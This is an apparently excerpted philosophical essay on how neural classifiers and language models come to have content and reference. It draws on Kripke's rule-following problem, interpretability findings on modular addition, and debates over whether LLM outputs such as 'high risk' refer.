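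Suppose we know that a function has this feature and that it turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2], [3, 2, 2] into [2, 2, 3], and [3, 1] into [1, 3]. We can work out what it does to [3, 2, 1, 2]. Each short list is the long one with one value removed, so each short result must be the long result with that value removed. The long result starts with 1, because 1 comes before both 2s in [1, 2, 2] and before 3 in [1, 3]. The two 2s come next, because they come before 3 in [2, 2, 3]. The function therefore turns [3, 2, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2, 3].

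Lewis and colleagues prove that this method works for every list with three or more different values. If the function also treats all values alike, one example is enough. If it turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], it can't leave [2, 4, 3] unchanged, as a quus-like rival to reversing might, because removing the 4 would then give [2, 3] instead of [3, 2].

The theorem shows what follows if a function meets the requirement, but no finite set of tests can show that a network meets it for every list. A function can also follow a sensible rule and still fail the requirement. For example, a function might repeat the first item once, the second twice and so on. If we remove the first item beforehand, the others move up, so the function repeats them fewer times. Ordinary addition also fails the requirement, because each column depends on carries from its neighbours. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic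 could question the requirement itself, for instance by suggesting that "remove" has always meant something different for very long lists.

A bank could similarly require that being a freelancer never change the output of the small classifier with 32 kinds of applicant. The 32 kinds would then form 16 pairs, with the two kinds in each pair differing only in whether the applicant is a freelancer. If the 20 labels covered at least one kind in each pair, and agreed where they covered both, they would determine the output for all 32 kinds. But the bank would need a reason for the requirement, and that reason would depend on which property it wanted the output to track. Being a freelancer might not affect whether people repay but might greatly affect what assessors think of them.

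### Addition on a circle

Researchers can also look for the rule inside the network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, but only much later began to get the others right.

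The network worked by adding angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Eight o'clock is 240 degrees and seven hours are 210. Together they make 450, which is a full turn plus 90, so the hand points to 3. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w is the size of one step round the circle. It combines two numbers using a rule from school trigonometry, together with the matching rule for sines:

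cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. If one step were 1/113 of a turn, the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998, too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network instead uses five circles, on which one step is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn. If the five scores were added with equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

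When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five circles, the network did much worse, and when they removed everything else, it did slightly better. They also found that this mechanism had started to form long before the network got new pairs right. The network answered the training pairs correctly throughout, so nobody could tell from those answers whether it had memorized them or was calculating them.

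Other networks do the same task by finding the midpoint between two points on the circle. The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum of the two numbers. Researchers call this method the "pizza" and the adding of angles the "clock". They often identify a network's method by measuring how much of the network's output each method's formula explains, but *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81 per cent of the variation in artificial outputs made with the other. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat both as versions of one method, in which each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates and the groups have only one candidate in common. So whether two networks add in the same way depends partly on how abstractly we describe their methods.

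Language models not trained specifically to add seem to do something similar. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three of them on numbers from 0 to 99. Each model represents a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and represents the sum in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that produces the representation of the sum. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that such models instead rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which, for example, some neurons favour answers in a certain range.

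### What a mechanism can settle

We can learn more from a network's mechanism than from a list of its past answers. If the network switched from addition to another function at 57, something in it would have to respond differently to larger numbers, and engineers could look for it. The mechanism also gives us a reason to expect particular answers to sums that nobody has tried. This is some progress against the sceptic, but less for addition that wraps round at 113, because researchers can check every pair of numbers.

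But mechanisms can malfunction. One of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models, GPT-J, got about a fifth of its sums wrong. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 74 per cent were off by exactly 10. The researchers first suspected a failure to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units required a carry. They concluded that the fault was probably in how the model reads off the answer, since numbers 10 apart have the same place on the circle that repeats every 10.

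This is a good causal explanation, but describing one stage as faulty assumes that the model is supposed to add. The whole mechanism also computes, without error, a function whose output is 10 less than the sum for some inputs. Kripke made the same point about a machine with a stuck gear. Similarly, the "noise" in Qwen3-4B counts as noise only if the carry should have been 1.

The conflicting signals inside Qwen3-4B are more helpful. On the natural reading, they can't both be right, just as Tom's three statements about bloofs and miggles can't all be true. This gives us some reason to call the output a mistake without asking what anyone intended. But the reason is limited, because Wen and colleagues used correct arithmetic to identify the signals, and the conflict alone doesn't show which signal is wrong.

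This hardly matters for addition, since people already know what the answer should be, and Barman and colleagues chose their tasks partly for that reason. Engineers who found the part of SmartCredit that lowers freelancers' scores would not already know what those scores should be.

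## Copied, retrained and prompted classifiers

SmartCredit's engineers trained it once and left it alone, but engineers copy most real networks to other computers, adapt them to new jobs and let some go on learning. In Kripke's theory, a name keeps its reference because speakers intend it to, but a network has no intentions. Cappelen and Dever describe four cases in which something other than intentions would have to determine whether a classifier still represents the same property.

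### Ducks in Oslo and Austin

Engineers in Oslo train a network on photographs of ducks, and its output comes to be about ducks. They then email a copy of the network to Austin. The copy has the same weights but has never processed a training photograph.

The natural answer is that the copy's output is about ducks, just as a photocopy of a map of Oslo is still a map of Oslo. This affects which outputs count as mistakes. Suppose the copy outputs "duck" for a pied-billed grebe, a small diving bird found in Texas that looks like a duck but isn't one. If the copy has the same content as the Oslo network, this is a mistake. If copying doesn't preserve content, the copy's content depends on what people in Austin do with the program, and the output may be correct if they are happy to count grebes. Both the shared-property view and the coder-intention view can give the natural answer if they treat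 the original's training as the copy's training too. But if a computer produced the same weights by chance, like Davidson's swamp duplicate, there would be no earlier training to treat as its own.

In another case, engineers have a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and want one that recognises eiders. Instead of collecting photographs of eiders, they give a second program the old weights and a description of an eider's typical colouring, and it adjusts the weights. The new network recognises eiders reliably, though not perfectly. Suppose 90 of the 100 new photographs it marks as hits show eiders. Ten of the hits are wrong if the output is about eiders, but nearly all are wrong if it is still about Pacific black ducks. The first reading is much more natural, but neither anchoring view, as stated, supports it, because nobody labelled a photograph of an eider.

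We could say that a classifier's content depends on what last guided a change to its weights. Copying is meant to preserve the weights, so the content stays the same, but the reweighting was meant to make the classifier recognise eiders, so the content changes. A memory fault also changes the weights, but nothing guides it, so a faulty duck recogniser still represents ducks and is bad at recognising them.

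This rule leaves the role of the description unclear. Male eiders are mostly black and white, and females are brown. Suppose the description covers only the male. If the engineers used it just to pick out the kind of bird they wanted, the output means "eider" and the network is wrong whenever it misses a female. If the description gives the content, the output means "bird with this colouring" and the network is right to leave her out. The engineers' purpose favours the first reading. There would be less evidence for choosing between the readings if one program had written the description and another had applied it, without anyone asking for eiders.

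### A cancer detector that revises its own categories

In the third case, a network learns to detect early cancer from cases that doctors have labelled. The doctors then let it search new cases for further patterns and adjust its own categories, until its classifications contradict many of the original labels. Cappelen and Dever describe three ways this could happen. The network may have become better than the doctors at detecting cancer. It may have found a sounder medical category, because "cancer" turns out to group different conditions and separate similar ones. Or it may have drifted to features of blood chemistry that are of no medical interest.

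The number of disagreements doesn't show which of these has happened. Suppose the network now rejects the labels of 300 of the 10,000 original patients. The hospital would have to find out what happened to those 300. If biopsies and later illnesses mostly support the network, it has become a better detector of cancer. If they mostly support the labels, the hospital could study the patients the network groups together. If those patients all respond to the same drug, even though pathologists would diagnose cancer in only some of them, the network may have found a sounder category. If they share nothing except their blood chemistry, the network has probably drifted. But until somebody develops the drug, the hospital might not be able to tell a sounder category from drift.

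These tests show what the network now sorts by, but not what its output "cancer" is about. On the coder-intention view, the output is about cancer in all three cases, because that is what the doctors meant by the label. This seems right for the better detector, and also for the one that has drifted, which most people would call broken. The shared-property view does worse with the better detector, because it counts the network as wrong whenever the network corrects a doctor's mistaken label, as happened with Pat's label.

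The coder-intention view has more trouble with the sounder category. If the output still means cancer, the network makes more mistakes as it becomes more useful. We could say instead that its content has changed, but then we must explain why a change of category alters the content only when the result is useful. Knowledge maximisation provides an explanation, because doctors would learn a great deal by reading the output as the sounder category and little of value by reading it as blood chemistry. The rule about what guided the changes is less helpful. If the hospital sent biopsy results back to the network, its adjustments would be directed at detecting cancer, but in Cappelen and Dever's case the network only looks for patterns.

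They add in a footnote that a human researcher's work could develop in any of these three ways while the researcher went on using the word "cancer", and that it is unclear how different this is from the network's case. One difference is that the researcher's colleagues can object to the new usage or adopt it. Doctors could also adopt the network's category. In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever suggest that when a diagnostic system finds a new category, we could introduce a word that applies to exactly what the system picks out. The system could then never misapply the word. So that the network can still make mistakes, doctors could instead treat the patients it flags as a sample, as in Kripke's baptism of gold, and use the word for whatever condition almost all of them share.

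### "Safe" in Oslo and "unsafe" in Stockholm

Lockdown, the system in the last of the four cases, uses data on weather, crime, disease and much else to classify going outdoors as safe or unsafe. Albert runs it in Oslo and gets "safe", while Beth runs it in Stockholm and gets "unsafe". The outputs don't conflict, because they are about different places. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the output depend on its context, and what counts as the context.

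The property itself may not change from place to place. SmartCredit's "high risk" is about Lucie on one run and Simon on another, but it expresses the same property. Likewise, "safe" could always express the property of being a place where it is safe to go outdoors, with each run applying it to a different place. Training on labelled cases from many cities would support this reading. If all the cases came from Oslo, those labelled "safe" would also share the property of having conditions that are safe in Oslo, where people own winter boots and the city grits the pavements. Austin after a moderate snowfall might have that property without being safe.

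It isn't always obvious which place a run is about. Albert might enter data for Bergen, where his mother lives, while the computer doing the calculation is in Ireland. Cappelen and Dever take the output to be about the place Lockdown evaluates, in this case Bergen. Safety also varies between people: an icy street may be safe for Albert but not for his mother. If neither the labels nor the inputs distinguish between people, "safe" is about people in general, and his mother shouldn't take it as advice about herself.

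### A classifier with instructions but no labels

A bank can now sort applicants without labelling any files, by giving each application to a general-purpose language model and instructing it to classify the applicant as "high risk" or "low risk". There are then no labelled applicants who could share a property, and no coder who meant something by the labels.

On either view, labels from the model's earlier training don't establish that "high risk" is about default. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in human texts, so each passage is an example and the next word is its label. The passages labelled "high" have in common only that a writer continued them with "high". The writers also aren't coders in the relevant sense, since someone who writes "the tide is high" isn't marking the words "the tide is" as having a property.

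Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest that a language model's words have the same reference as the words in its training texts. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand spell out, by chance, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. He has read only one short article about Peano, which wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because his use of the name traces back to Peano through other people's uses. If a language model learned from the same article and produced the same sentence, its use of "Peano" would trace back to him in a similar way.

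Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer the objection that a language model can't refer to anything because its only input is strings of symbols. They point out that people wrote these strings and used the words in them to refer to things. They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer, since that depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, or stands in some other suitable relation to one. But they think isolation from the world doesn't by itself prevent reference. Izzy, another of their characters, has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with other people is text on a screen. Most people would still say that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes about him.

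This account gives Lucie a better answer than SmartCredit's training did. A loan officer who calls a freelancer high risk is describing the applicant, not what assessors tend to think, and would take the remark back on learning that freelancers usually repay. If the model inherits this meaning, it is wrong about Lucie when it outputs "high risk". It could be wrong because many of its training texts express distrust of freelancers, just as Luke is wrong because of a bad article.

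The account must extend beyond names to cover "high risk". *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch 2025) extends it to natural-kind words such as "gold" and to words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard". Koch draws on Sally Haslanger's view that people can use examples to fix the meaning of a word for any fairly objective type, even if they can't define the word. Having defaulted is probably objective enough for this to work. But "high risk" also needs a cut-off, and a 5 per cent chance of default may be high for a mortgage and low for a credit card. The inherited meaning may therefore leave some borderline applicants for whom neither answer is clearly wrong.

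The phrase "high risk" also needs its own connection to human usage. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that words can get their reference through a causal chain from human texts, without human supervision. On their view, a model that picks single words at random, weighted by how common they are, could produce a "Shakespeare" that refers to Shakespeare. But its strings of words would not form meaningful phrases, because the way it combines words has no connection to the way people combine them. This is a smaller problem for the bank, because a modern language model has learned from many texts that use "high risk" as a phrase.

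### Whether the model needs an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models' outputs have meaning, partly because the models lack the intention that Kripke required. Fintan Mallory similarly objects that a chatbot doesn't deliberately repeat the words in its training data.

One possible reply is that the required intention is very modest. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the demand that a speaker intend to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, because Luke would then be talking about Gödel. A more plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use a word as one's community does. Young children can meet this requirement before they can explain what reference is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models can meet it.

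Koch assumes that language models can't intend to keep a name's reference, and argues that they don't need to. On Koch's reading, Kripke required this intention in order to rule out cases like the aardvark called Napoleon. Engineers build language models to use words as people use them in the training texts, so the design also rules out such cases. Koch thinks that after someone has learned a name, it keeps its reference unless they form an intention to use it differently, which a model without intentions can't do.

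Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that models don't use words the way people do. They represent words as lists of numbers, and they can't look at a beach ball and describe it as red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that designers can aim for the same usage through a different mechanism, and that people often refer to things they couldn't recognise. This is convincing for names, since Luke couldn't recognise Peano either.

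To avoid the dispute about design, Green argues that someone who repeats a Swahili sentence, knowing only which word is the noun and which is the verb, still produces a sentence with its usual meaning. Green adds that a language model's grasp of grammar is at least as good. Koch replies that even this requires an intention to speak the language, since a person who makes a sound like "go" while coughing hasn't said "go". But to explain how a model keeps a name's reference, Koch needed something other than an intention, and Green could perhaps appeal to the model's design in the same way.

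Another way to do without the intention draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers can meet the thing named and add information about it, while consumers only use the information they receive, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that language models are consumers. Evans did require speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because many words have more than one meaning, but Grindrod thinks the surrounding text can settle which meaning applies. Mandelkern and Linzen make the same point about "Kim won't eat the kiwi", since a model's internal states for "kiwi" the bird and "kiwi" the fruit are likely to differ, as researchers have found for other ambiguous words.

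In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler accepts that the outputs of language models have meaning but denies that the models join human chains of communication, because training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. Someone might similarly count the uses of "and" in Kant's books without caring what Kant meant. In Wheeler's view, the outputs have meaning because the designers intended the system to give true and relevant answers. A thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees is displaying a truth for a similar reason, though it has no intentions. Part of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's description of how it works, which adds little to the public descriptions it learned from. Wheeler and Koch disagree less than it seems, since both hold that the outputs get their meaning from human writing together with a design that worked. On either account, the output "high risk"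 is wrong if the applicant is a good risk.

### Feedback, copies and internal models

Some philosophers think that a language model needs more than text for its words or internal states to be about the world. Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière set two conditions. The model's internal states must carry information about the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. Learning to predict words may not provide that function. Grindrod points out that a model could learn to predict an invented language very well even if none of its words referred to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that human feedback could supply that function, since people rate a chatbot's answers partly for truth and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.

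Grindrod doubts that feedback could determine whether a model means anything, because it contributes relatively little to the abilities that make people ask the question. GPT-3, for example, improved on earlier models at many tasks before any training on feedback. This isn't a strong objection, because feedback could contribute little to a model's abilities and still give its outputs meaning, just as a signature is a small part of a contract but makes it binding.

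Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises a more serious one. Suppose a language model is already so good at conversation that training on feedback leaves every weight unchanged. If feedback is necessary for reference, the trained model's words refer and the untrained model's don't, although the two models are identical. If people then copy both files thousands of times, only the copies of the trained model will produce words that refer. Søgaard finds this absurd. An externalist can accept that identical things sometimes differ in content, as Oscar and his Twin Earth duplicate do, but their two Earths contained different liquids. This feedback changed nothing, so it is hard to see why it should matter.

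Søgaard also thinks that a model's training history is not enough by itself to determine meaning. Two models trained on the same texts may both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has connected slamming with doors and the other because it has connected Benny with doors. The first seems to understand the sentence better. Søgaard concludes that meaning depends both on a model's internal picture of how things are related and on outside causes, including its training data, the developers who select and test it, and the people who label examples or give feedback.

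Someone who accepts inherited reference can reply that understanding a word and referring with it are different, as Putnam's use of "elm" showed. If one bank's model judges applicants by their debts and another's by their surnames, "high risk" may mean the same in both, and the second model is worse at applying it. This reply keeps the standard for errors separate from the model's abilities, as Lucie needs. Rhee accepts that models inherit reference but thinks the history doesn't explain how a model uses the reference it inherits. "Paris" can refer to the city in France or the one in Texas, and something inside the model has to select the right one for each context. For a bank's model, this would include treating "high risk" as a matter of debt rather than surgery or flooding.

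### When a prompt or new labels change the meaning

The bank can also define the category in its prompt, for example by telling the model to classify anyone without savings as "high risk". An applicant with no savings, no debts and a secure job is then high risk by the bank's definition, but probably not in the ordinary sense. If the model outputs "low risk", the bank will say that the model didn't follow the instruction. The bank's definition therefore seems to determine whether the output is correct, even though the model learned the words from texts that use them differently.

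Inherited reference can allow for this. Koch thinks a chatbot may be able to inherit the reference of a name from a user's message, though only for that conversation, since most chatbots aren't later trained on their prompts. A definition could work the same way. People define words for special purposes in contracts and textbooks, and then keep to those definitions. A model that follows the bank's definition is continuing a practice it learned from human texts.

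Examples in a prompt are less clear than a definition. Suppose the bank gives no definition but includes ten files it has labelled, and the five marked "high risk" all belong to freelancers with savings. The bank has now acted as a coder by labelling cases, so the two anchoring views apply again, alongside the ordinary English meaning of "high risk". The shared-property view allows "freelancer with savings" as a candidate, but the ordinary meaning doesn't. If the bank would change the labels on learning that all five had repaid their loans, it was using the words in their ordinary sense and chose bad examples.

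The same conflict can arise if the bank fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose the examples are 50,000 old files in which assessors marked reliable freelancers as "high risk". The assessors meant the ordinary words and misjudged the people, so the fine-tuned model is wrong about Lucie on both the coder-intention view and the inherited meaning. If the bank had instead decided to use "high risk" as a code for "send this file to a manager", it would have given the words a new use, as Kripke did with his aardvark's name. Koch's argument from design doesn't rule this out, since it allows that developers could train a system to depart from human usage.

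A mistake in preparing the labels is a harder case, because nobody intends to change the meaning. Suppose an engineer accidentally swaps the two labels in all 50,000 files, and the model learns to output "high risk" for safe applicants. The labels are words that already had a meaning before the fine-tuning, so it is more natural to say that the model is wrong about nearly everyone than that its content is reversed. When an engineer reversed SmartCredit's training, there was some reason to say that the content was reversed, because its labels entered the training only as numbers.

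That could change if nobody noticed the swap. Evans argued that a name's reference can shift by accident, as it did with "Madagascar", which named part of the African mainland until travellers mistook it for the name of the island. On his theory, a name refers to the main source of the information that people associate with it. If the bank found the swapped labels after a week, it would say that the outputs had been wrong. But if its staff spent ten years learning from experience that people marked "high risk" pay their debts, "high risk" might come to mean that an applicant is safe, though it would be hard to say when the meaning changed.
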